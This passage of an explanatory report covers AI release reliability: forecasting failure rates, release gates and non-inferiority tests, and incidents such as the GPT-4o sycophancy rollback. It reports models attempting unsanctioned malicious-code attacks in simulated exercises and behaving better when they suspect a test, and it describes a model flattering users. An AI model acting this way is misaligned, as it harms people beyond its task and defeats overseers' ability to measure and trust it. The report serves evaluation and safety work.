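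A developer therefore can't find out how an agent will behave by asking it questions, even direct ones. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over to conversations better than to long, difficult tasks.

They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated exercises, with the safeguards that normally block such activity turned off. The table lists the models by product line, oldest first.

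| Line | Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| | Opus 5 | 1% |
| | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Mythos | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| GPT | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Harmful actions became rarer with each newer model in the two Claude lines and more common with each newer GPT model. GPT-6 Astra took harmful actions more often than its predecessor, though it hallucinated much less. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but attacked far more often.

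A more capable model can cause more harm even if it is no more willing to. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 did not attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as failing to open an account. The newer models more often reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the exercise. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore reflect a lack of skill more than good judgment, and a successor with the same judgment and more skill would score worse.

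Instructions also made a large difference. In an earlier round of tests reported in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to the ten exercises that had provoked the most attacks: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The number of runs with an attack fell from 26 out of 50 to 4 out of 49.

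### When a model suspects a test

The improvement in the Claude models is hard to interpret because the newer ones more often recognized that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much higher rates in its successors. If a model behaves well only when it detects a possible test, its score will rise as it gets better at detecting tests, even if its conduct in ordinary use doesn't change.

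Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test, and attacks in a share a of the other runs. If it suspects a test in a share s of all runs, the measured attack rate is

(1 − s) × a

If a is 60%, a model that suspects a test 2% of the time has a measured rate of 59%. If its successor suspects one 90% of the time, the measured rate drops to 6%, even though a hasn't improved. To reach Mythos 5.1's 0.3% with the same a, the successor would have to suspect a test in 99.5% of runs, so part of the fall is probably real improvement. But a model can suspect a test without writing it down, so its written reasoning isn't a reliable measure of s.

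XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the change. Anthropic has looked for this awareness inside its models as well as in their reasoning. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), it influenced the model's choices in 32% of Anthropic's audit conversations with Opus 5, 35% with Mythos 5.1, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 43% with Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, so readers don't know how far to adjust that model's other safety results.

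For GPT-6 Astra, the test may instead overstate how often the model would attack a live network. It described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the other models. A model that treats its environment as fake may attack more freely than it would on a live network, which could explain part of the rise across the GPT models. AISI still counts such attacks as evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated in July, when the target was a real person.

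## Forecasting the failure rate of the next release

Failure rates have risen at too many releases to assume that the next one will be an improvement, but past releases provide enough information for a rough forecast. The forecast should give probabilities, such as a 25% chance that the rate rises, because a single predicted number would hide how much the rate varies between releases.

### Writing a question that has an answer

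Many public questions about AI reliability are too vague to settle. On Manifold, a prediction market where people bet mostly with play money, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* relied on its author to judge whether the problem had been fixed. *AI honesty #1* allows its author to settle it by "subjective impression". People who bet on such questions have to forecast the author's opinion as well as the models' performance.

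A better question names the model family, the test version, the settings, the denominator and the date. For example:

> On June 30, 2027, will Artificial Analysis' website show a lower hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1 for the next Claude Opus model after Opus 5.5 than for Opus 5.5, with both at maximum effort? The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including abstentions.

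The settings matter because Artificial Analysis lists the same model separately at each effort level. Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% at "max" and 67% at "xhigh". The forecasting question should be void if Anthropic releases no new Opus model by the date, or if the benchmark's questions or grader change and nobody retests Opus 5.5. The website's headline rates are whole percentages, so a tie is possible and should count as "no".

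### Past changes on a logarithmic scale

The next step is to collect the family's past changes in failure rate. Percentage points are a poor unit for this. Nielsen's trend line, which falls by 3 points every year, eventually predicts negative hallucination rates. Percentage points also make a fall from 40% to 37% equal to a fall from 4% to 1%, although the second removes three-quarters of the failures.

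Logarithms avoid both problems. The change at each release is

d = ln(new rate ÷ old rate)

A change of −0.3 lowers the rate by 26%, whatever it was before, and a change of +0.3 raises it by 35%. The predicted rate never reaches zero, but it can exceed 100%. For example, a model with a rate of 92% would reach 102% after a change of +0.1. For rates above about 50%, the logarithm of the odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), is safer because it can't produce an impossible rate.

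On the original AA-Omniscience test, the hallucination rates of the Opus models went from 48% to 61%, 36% and 50%. The changes are +0.24, −0.53 and +0.33, with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.47. Three changes are too few to establish a trend, so a forecaster should combine them with changes in other families:

combined mean = (n × own mean + k × others' mean) ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the number of changes in the family's own record, and k is the number of changes at which the family's own average would count as much as the other families' average. A small k makes sense if families differ a lot from one another, and a large k makes sense if they are alike but their individual changes are erratic.

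The GPT, Fable, Grok and Gemini lines provide seven more changes, with an average of −0.54. With k = 4, the combined mean for Opus is

(3 × 0.01 + 4 × −0.54) ÷ 7 ≈ −0.30

This estimate is probably too optimistic. Testers tend to publicize large improvements, and some of the seven changes compare results from different graders or question sets. More fundamentally, it is unclear how much an old system's record can reveal about its replacement. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) note that engineers have long used such records for machines but that applying them to software is harder, and they propose a conservative Bayesian method for doing so.

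### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the changes per release are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4. These inputs are illustrative. The mean matches the combined estimate for Opus, but the standard deviation is a little smaller than in the Opus record.

The failure rate rises if the change is above zero, which is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75 standard deviations above the mean. A normal variable lands that far above its mean, or farther, about 23% of the time. The chance of a fall is therefore about 77%, and the chance that four releases in a row all bring a fall is

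0.773⁴ ≈ 36%

Over four releases, the changes add up to −1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √4 = 0.8. Zero is therefore 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives about a 7% chance that the failure rate ends up higher than it started. The median rate after four releases is e^(−1.2), or about 30% of the starting rate.

For a model that now fails 20% of the time, the forecast looks like this:

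| | Median failure rate | 80% range | Chance that it is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one release | 14.8% | 8.9–24.7% | 23% |
| After four releases | 6.0% | 2.2–16.8% | 7% |

Under this forecast, the failure rate has a 93% chance of being lower after four releases, but only a little over a one-in-three chance of falling at every one of them.

### When one change affects the next

The changes may not be independent. If the forecaster has misjudged how quickly this developer is improving its models, every forecast will be wrong in the same direction. A positive correlation between the changes allows for this. The table below varies the correlation between every pair of changes while keeping the mean and standard deviation of each change the same.

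| Correlation | All four releases bring a fall | Rate is higher after four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 7% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 17% |

The chance of a rise at the next release is 23% in every row. But correlation makes long runs of improvement and long runs of disappointment more likely, so the four-release forecast becomes much less certain. With a correlation of 0.5, the 80% range for the example model is about 1% to 30%.

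Neighboring changes can also be negatively correlated. If a test overstates one model's failure rate, that model will look like a setback and its successor like a recovery. Developers may also respond to a bad release by concentrating on what went wrong. With a correlation of −0.4 between neighboring changes and none between the others, the chance that the failure rate is higher after four releases than before them drops from 7% to about 1%, although the rate also becomes less likely to fall four times in a row. A negative correlation would produce a zigzag like the one in the Opus record, but three changes are too few to establish one.

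### Six measures instead of one

Buyers usually care about several kinds of failure, and the more they track, the more likely it is that one gets worse. If each of six independent measures has a 10% chance of worsening, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

If each of the six measures had the 23% chance of worsening from the worked example, and they were independent, the chance that at least one worsens would be 79%. Real measures aren't independent, since a model that guesses more will probably do worse on several hallucination tests at once. If each measure has a 10% chance of worsening, the chance that at least one does could be anywhere from 10%, if they always worsen together, to 60%, if no two ever do.

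A new release nearly always improves on some measures and gets worse on others, so a forecaster should choose the measures before seeing the results. Otherwise, critics and developers can each pick the measures that support their case.

### When to widen the forecast

Past changes are a poor guide if the next release differs from earlier ones in an important way. The forecast should be wider if:

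- the developer has adopted a new training method
- the tester has changed the questions or the grader
- the product has a new default setting, such as less time to reason or automatic web search
- the developer has made the model guess more, or abstain more

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) shows how much the last two can matter. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots began searching the web and stopped declining to answer. Non-responses fell from 31% to zero, and the share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, a change of +0.66. In the worked example, a single release has less than a 1% chance of a rise that large.

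NewsGuard (2025) also uses a broader fail rate, which counts non-responses as well as false claims and fell from 49% to 35% over the same year. Two forecasters who hadn't agreed on which responses count as failures could both have claimed to be right.

The result also depends on which months are compared. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), eleven chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time in July, compared with 35% a month later. If NewsGuard had compared August 2024 with July 2025, it would have found almost no increase. Chatbots are unlikely to have become that much worse in a month, so the difference probably reflects which false stories were circulating more than any change in the chatbots.

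A simple way to widen a forecast is to mix two distributions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the next release resembles earlier ones, and a 20% chance that something important has changed. In the second case, the forecaster might expect no improvement on average and double the standard deviation to 0.8. The chance of a rise is then

0.8 × 23% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 28%

This is only 5 points higher than before, but the chance that the failure rate at least doubles rises from 0.7% to more than 4%. A doubling happened with o3 on PersonQA, so the wider forecast is more believable.

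### How public forecasts turned out

The best-known forecast about hallucinations comes from Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of the AI company Inflection, who posted in June 2023 that they would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Zach Stein-Perlman quoted the post in a reply to Leong's (2023) forum question, *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI Safety?*, and noted that Suleyman had added a clarification. According to Crovitz, in *AI gets accurate*, the AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against the forecast and complained that Suleyman counted hallucinations as "largely eliminated" even if a model was still wrong 20% of the time. That definition may be the clarification Stein-Perlman mentioned.

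The forecast was wrong in the ordinary sense of the words. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking gave false answers to 40% of SimpleQA questions, and the chatbots in NewsGuard's test repeated false claims 35% of the time. By the 20% standard, the result depends on the test, since some models had already made unsupported statements in fewer than 5% of their document summaries by January 2025. Even low rates may not reassure users, because they can't tell which answers are false. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) reported concerns that automated clinical notes can leave out, misstate or make up details.

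Other optimists made vaguer or bolder forecasts. In The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025), Marcus recalls that LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman offered in 2023 to bet that hallucinations would go away in three months, then declined a $100,000 wager. If Marcus remembers correctly, Hoffman was wrong. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar forecast by Raza Habib, a former Google AI researcher. A year later, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which hallucinated more than their predecessors. This doesn't prove Habib wrong, because a problem can be solvable before anyone has solved it, and OpenAI has since argued that a model can avoid hallucinations by abstaining.

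In June 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an audience in Delhi that hallucinations would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half to two years (Fortune, 2023). He didn't specify a measure, so the forecast is hard to score. The two years ended shortly after OpenAI's hallucination rates rose with o3 and shortly before they fell with GPT-5.

Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted that AI models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. Judging by NewsGuard's own figures, the prediction looked right at first and wrong later. In its 2023 tests, ChatGPT and Google's Bard spread 80% to 98% of the falsehoods they were given. In August 2024, the rate for ten chatbots was 18%, although NewsGuard may not have tested them in the same way. That rate nearly doubled over the following year.

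Pessimists made mistakes too. In February 2023, Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's Bing, wrote that clamping down on hallucinations produced a boring model that answered "I don't know" all the time or only read out search results (post preserved in Willison, 2023). He was describing the technology of the time, but his remark would have been much too pessimistic as a forecast, since Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and only about 5% wrongly.

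The linguist Emily Bender told Fortune in 2023 that hallucination "isn't fixable". She may still be right, since hallucinations haven't disappeared, but anyone who took her to mean that rates would stay high was wrong. Extrapolating a trend can also be too pessimistic. In 2025, METR reported that its time horizon was doubling every seven months, which implies growth by a factor of 3.3 in a year. At the more recent pace of doubling every four months, it would grow by a factor of 8.

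Late in 2025, Manifold's traders gave an 8% chance that hallucinations would be "fixed" by the end of the year. They did better than Suleyman, but their forecast was easier because they had only a few weeks left to predict.

### Scoring forecasts one release at a time

One success or failure is weak evidence about a forecasting method. Software engineers had similar trouble judging reliability growth models, which could give very different predictions for the same program. *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions* (Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood, 1986) gave users a way to find the most suitable model for each program instead of looking for one that was best for all of them. Each model forecasts the next failure using only earlier data. The analyst records what happens, adds it to the data and repeats the forecast. This tests how well a model predicts new failures rather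 than how well it fits past ones.

In *Analysis of predictive quality of software reliability models*, Abdel-Ghaly (1986) tested models on Musa's record of a program that failed 136 times. Each model forecast the 36th gap between failures from the first 35, then the 37th from the first 36, and so on, making 101 forecasts. After each failure, Abdel-Ghaly calculated the probability that the model had given to a gap at least as short as the actual one. If a model is accurate, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Jelinski–Moranda model's were too low because the program kept failing sooner than the model predicted. The Littlewood–Verrall model, by contrast, was too pessimistic.

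Checking the probabilities in order can reveal a drift that their overall spread doesn't show. For the Jelinski–Moranda model, 24 of the first 55 probabilities were above one half, but only 10 of the last 46 were, so its predictions had become more overoptimistic as testing went on.

An even spread doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Miller suggested a crude method that forecasts the next gap from the average of the last two. Its probabilities were more evenly spread than either model's, but its forecasts swung so wildly that they were useless. To detect this problem, Abdel-Ghaly multiplied the probability densities that each method gave to the actual gaps. The product, called the prequential likelihood, is higher for a method that is both accurate and precise. The Jelinski–Moranda model had a prequential likelihood about 6 million times that of the crude method.

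The comparison between the two growth models was much less stable. After about 60 forecasts, the prequential likelihood favored Jelinski–Moranda by 6.5 to 1, but by the last failure it favored Littlewood–Verrall by more than 200 to 1. Across all the data sets, no model was reliably the best. Similarly, when Yim compared four methods for forecasting outages, the most accurate one depended on the cause of the outage.

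The same checks work for AI releases. The table below shows how the illustrative forecast, with a mean of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, would have done on the three Opus changes. The last column is the probability the forecast gave to a result at least as good as the actual one. High values mean the forecast was too optimistic.

| Step | Actual change | Forecast probability of doing at least this well |
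|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 → Opus 4.6 | +0.24 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.7 | −0.53 | 28% |
| Opus 4.7 → Opus 5 | +0.33 | 94% |

Two of the three values are above 90%, which would happen only about 3% of the time if the forecast were accurate. The test slightly favors the forecast, because the combined mean of −0.30 was calculated partly from these three changes. A forecast of no change on average, with the same standard deviation, has a prequential likelihood 2.5 times as high.

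That is a reason to expect less improvement from the next Opus model, but not to abandon the other families' record, because the wrong growth model once led by 6.5 to 1 after 60 forecasts. Littlewood (2025) points out in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* that published failure data are still scarce. Forecasting ten model families with three releases a year each would take two years to produce 60 results.

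## Deciding whether a new model should replace the old one

A forecast estimates the chance that the next release will be worse. Once the release exists, its developer and customers can test it, but they have to decide what result would justify switching. A test that a new version must pass before it replaces the old one is called a release gate.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

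A statistical test that doesn't find the new model significantly worse is not enough reason to accept it, because a small or noisy test rarely finds a significant difference. Suppose a tester asks only four questions, and the old model gets them all right and the new one gets them all wrong. The difference isn't statistically significant, because a coin lands on tails four times in a row about 6% of the time, and the usual limit is 5%. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional p-value can count against the hypothesis of no difference but never in its favor.

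A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The new model has to show that it is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, set out the two rules side by side. If D is the measured change in score, σ its standard error and ε the margin, then at the 5% level the new model passes if

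no significant harm: D + 1.645σ ≥ −ε

non-inferiority: D − 1.645σ ≥ −ε

More noise increases σ, which makes the upper rule easier to pass and the lower rule harder. In one of their examples, the new model is actually 20 points worse, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The upper rule accepts this model 56% of the time, and the lower rule accepts it less than 0.1% of the time.

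Zhang and colleagues also simulated a gate that checked 32 groups of tasks, with 512 examples in each, where the new model was unacceptably worse in one group. The rule of no significant harm accepted the model in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for non-inferiority. With a single group, the rule of no significant harm accepted it in 92.7% of trials. The rate was higher with 32 groups because the usual correction for multiple comparisons requires stronger evidence of harm in each group.

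The 99.7% makes the rule look a little worse than it is, because the model's true loss was 2.2 points, only 0.2 over the margin. But the example with a 20-point loss shows that a noisy test can miss a serious decline too.

### A non-inferiority test on paired results

Medical researchers use non-inferiority trials when they expect a simpler treatment to work about as well as the standard one. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) applies the same idea to predictive models, since a cheaper new model may be worth having even if it isn't more accurate.

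Suppose a company gives both models the same 1,000 tasks. The new model fails 40 that the old one completed, and completes 30 that the old one failed. On the other 930, the results are the same. The net loss is

(40 − 30) ÷ 1,000 = 1.0 point

The variance formula in Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, uses only the shares of tasks lost and gained:

standard error = √[(0.04 + 0.03 − 0.01²) ÷ 1,000] ≈ 0.84 points

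The one-sided 95% bound on the loss is therefore

1.0 + 1.645 × 0.84 ≈ 2.4 points

If the company had set a margin of 2 points, the new model fails. With a margin of 3, it would pass.

The new model would have passed an ordinary test for harm at either margin. The models disagreed on 70 tasks, and the new one did worse on 40 of them. A fair coin tossed 70 times gives at least 40 heads about 14% of the time, so the decline isn't statistically significant.

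The best estimate is still that the new model is 1 point worse, and failing the gate doesn't show that the gap is 2 points. The model would have passed with the same proportions on 1,900 tasks. If two models are equally good and disagree on 7% of tasks, a company needs about 1,100 tasks for an 80% chance of passing a gate with a 2-point margin, and about 4,300 for a 1-point margin.

Testing both models on the same tasks greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. If the old model were 80% accurate and the company tested the new one on a different set of 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 1.8 points and the bound 4.0. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing of results by task typically overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

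They also recommend removing tasks on which the models are unlikely to disagree, and were able to shorten the MMLU-Pro test by almost half while keeping most of the flips. This works well for detecting a decline, but a non-inferiority test still has to count the removed tasks in the denominator. Otherwise, a net loss of 10 tasks in 1,000 (1%) would look like 10 in 500 (2%).

The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, but real tasks often aren't. If the 1,000 questions come in groups of ten about the same document, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large. The bound rises to 3.3 points, so the new model would fail even a 3-point margin. *Beyond Point Estimates* covers tests for grouped data. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a gate with a simpler precaution, which is to count each family of related questions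 once.

### Choosing the margin and keeping to it

No formula gives the right margin. A 2-point loss may be fine for drafting emails if the new model costs half as much, but unacceptable for checking drug doses. The company has to set the margin before it sees the results, as with the measures in a forecast.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A model slightly beyond the margin has almost a 5% chance of passing by luck, so a developer who tests enough bad candidates will eventually approve one. When Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 unacceptable candidates, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials. Dividing the 5% limit by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A developer can also use practice tasks to choose one candidate and test only that one on fresh tasks, but every failed attempt then requires a new set of tasks.

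Small permitted losses also add up. If five releases in a row each lose 2 points and still pass, users end up 10 points worse off. Comparing each candidate with a fixed earlier release, as well as with the current one, prevents this.

### Separate limits for separate failures

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a model can pass on average and still fail completely at one critical workflow. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test tasks are refunds, and the new model fails all 20 after the old one passed them. If it also gains 30 tasks elsewhere, its overall score rises by one percentage point. A company therefore needs separate limits for the failures it cares about, such as false statements, unnecessary refusals and harmful actions.

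In *The Frontier Must Grow*, for example, a new model replaces the old one only if it does significantly better on the tasks it was meant to learn, loses no more than 5 points on the tests of any earlier release, and loses no more than 2 points on a fixed set of general tasks. The two limits on losses apply to the measured scores without allowing for sampling error, so they are weaker than non-inferiority tests with the same margins.

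If the model must pass every test, each test can stay at the 5% level. This is because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, a model that is too bad on any measure gets through only if it passes the test for that measure, which happens at most 5% of the time. But adding tests makes good models fail more often. If a good model has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten.

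Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recognize real images of handwritten digits, and further training raised average accuracy from 94.8% to 95.9%. Their gate still rejected every candidate, because it checked each of the ten digits separately with a margin of 3 points and had only 35 to 37 test images per digit. With so few images, their formula at the 5% level would require the new network to beat the old one by about 38 points on every digit. No network could do that when the old one was already about 95% accurate, so the gate prevented bad replacements only by rejecting every candidate.

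*AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that can promote a release, block it, or send it to people for review when the evidence is unclear. Reviewers cost money, though, and a deadline may affect their judgment more than it affects a formula.

### The rule of three

For some failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records, the company hopes to see none at all during testing. With a failure rate of p, the chance of n trials without a failure is again (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

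(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p this means

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure, a company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.1%, by the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

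Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials if none fail, but about 4,700 if one does. Some researchers use a two-sided interval, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 3.7, so Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.092% for 4,000 trials without a failure, while the rule of three gives 0.075%.

A failure rate below 0.1% may not be reassuring, because a service with 10 million daily requests could still have up to 10,000 failures a day. The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the tester notices every failure. If the tester misses half of them, 3,000 trials with no observed failures support only a rate below 0.2%.

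### Failures too rare to test for

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Seeing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years of testing with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

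*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains the reason for a target as strict as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Reliability growth models don't solve the problem, because rare faults take so long to appear. Butler and Finelli extended one program's growth curve to the level of reliability aviation requires, and found that exposing the last necessary fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns at much more ordinary levels of reliability. By one program's 40th failure, its testers had run it for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th failure the ratio had risen to 70.

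Updates make this worse because a repair can go wrong. Littlewood and Strigini therefore see a long run without failure as the only way to be confident in the repaired program. The old model's clean record is some evidence about a retrained model, but not nearly enough to rule out a one-in-a-million failure.

Chatbots don't need to be as safe as aircraft, and developers can run many copies at once. For short tasks that a computer can check, 3 million trials may be practical. But if an expert needs five minutes to check each answer, even 3,000 trials take 250 hours, and a developer would have to repeat that work for every release.

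It therefore makes more sense to limit the damage from the rarest failures than to try to prove that they won't happen. A company can require a person to approve large refunds, or keep copies of files that an agent deletes. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which calls for minimum reliability scores before deployment, adds that ways to undo an agent's actions matter most when nobody checks its work.

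### A small share of traffic first

Tests contain only the tasks someone thought of, so the next step is to give the new model a small, random share of real requests. Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day, and the new model fails on 3% of them instead of 2%. Switching all requests to the new model would cause 10,000 extra failures a day. Switching 1% would cause 100 extra failures a day, and one day's 10,000 requests would be enough to detect the increase.

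Rare failures take much longer to appear. If one request in 100,000 goes seriously wrong, the 1% trial will produce such a case every ten days on average. Ruling out that rate would take 30 days without such a failure, by the rule of three.

The trial delays the release for everyone else, and the developer has to run both models in the meantime. The trial also loses the advantage of pairing, because each request goes to only one model. The developer could run both models on the same requests and show users only the old model's answers, but that roughly doubles the computing cost and doesn't suit agents, since two agents can't both issue the same refund.

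Monitoring more measures during the trial catches more problems but also raises more false alarms. Checking 20 measures daily, each at a 5% threshold, will produce about one false alarm a day even if nothing has changed. A bigger problem is that users often can't tell when an answer is bad, and sometimes prefer the bad answer.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts or encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update had passed the company's checks.

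The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The company weighed the good results against the testers' doubts and released the update.

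More users or a stricter margin might not have helped, because the user trial also relied on signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will become more flattering and then score higher in a trial based on their ratings. A gate needs at least one measure that the developer hasn't used to train the model.

OpenAI started the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the release reached all users within a day, there was little time for early complaints to stop it.

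OpenAI then changed its process in several ways:

- Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a launch, even if the evidence is only a tester's judgment and the user trial looks good.
- Tests for sycophancy became part of the launch process.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- The company will announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

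Before this, OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a launch. In this case, the testers had noticed something that the measurements didn't detect. Letting testers' doubts block a release will still sometimes delay a good model because somebody dislikes its tone.

### Being ready to go back

A rollback is only possible if the old version is ready to run. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, applications request a default model by name, and a rollback points that name at the release the current one was trained from. On a service as large as ChatGPT, a rollback takes longer, and the developer must pay for storage and spare server capacity that it may never use.

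Rolling back also causes regressions. In the example with 1,000 tasks, users would regain the 40 that the new model lost but lose the 30 that it gained, and some users may already have built something that relies on those 30. A rollback also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or paying the wrong person.

### Worse answers from the same model

Customers can protect themselves from unannounced updates by using a fixed model version, if the developer offers one, and switching only after their own tests. But a fixed version doesn't guarantee fixed quality. In August and September 2025, many of Anthropic's users got worse answers from models that hadn't changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarize the company's account of three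 faults in the systems that run its models:

- A routing error sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.
- Wrongly configured servers put odd characters or broken code into some answers from Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, made Haiku 3.5 choose worse responses for almost two weeks.

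According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), one of the faults lasted from August 5 to September 4. Each fault produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. An average failure rate would also have hidden much of the damage. If 16% of requests fail 10 percentage points more often, the overall rate rises by only 1.6 points, and for most of the month the affected share was below 16%.

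Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults, which user reports helped it find. It promised more sensitive tests, quality checks in more places, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising users' privacy. InfoQ quotes a software engineer, Mike Hearn, who thought this plan relied too much on testing the models and too little on unit tests, which check individual pieces of code. His criticism seems fair at least for the compiler fault, since that was a software fault that a small, exact test could have caught.

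Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode that followed in spring 2026. Three changes to the company's coding product made it worse, again without a change to the underlying models. One was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing. When Anthropic later ran broader tests, one showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the instruction. It now plans to run broad tests for every change to the product's standing instructions, and to release changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

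Customers should repeat their tests regularly, even when no new model has come out. Results will differ slightly between runs even if the model hasn't changed. Kübler and colleagues explain that the same model can give different answers on different hardware, or when the server processes a request alongside different ones, because the order of the calculations slightly changes how numbers are rounded. They cite work in which these rounding differences alone changed the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

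When a customer compares a new model with the old one, it makes sense to run both on the same day instead of relying on the old model's stored score. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that if the old version has also started to fail, the release be blocked until somebody finds out why. Otherwise the customer might blame the new model for failures caused by a broken server, or accept a worse model because the old one scored unusually low that day.

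A customer who stays on a fixed version of a model misses its successors' improvements and may eventually have to jump several releases at once when the developer retires it. Keeping the old model available after switching makes the switch easier and lets a company send it the requests that the new model is likely to get wrong, but the company then has two models to pay for, test and secure. The old model's faults also remain, since a non-inferiority test shows only that the new model is not much worse than the old one, not that the old one was good enough.

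### What waiting costs

While a company tests a better model, its users keep getting the old model's failures. Anthropic's investigation of problems with its coding product gives a small example. The company asked Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to review the code changes that had caused one of the problems, and only Opus 4.7 found the fault. A team that had kept Opus 4.6 as a precaution would have missed it.

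The chance of a rise from the worked forecast, 23%, can be used to estimate when a test is worth the delay. Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks a day. The new model has a 77% chance of causing 10 fewer failures a day and a 23% chance of causing 10 more. Switching immediately avoids, on average,

0.77 × 10 − 0.23 × 10 = 5.4 failures a day

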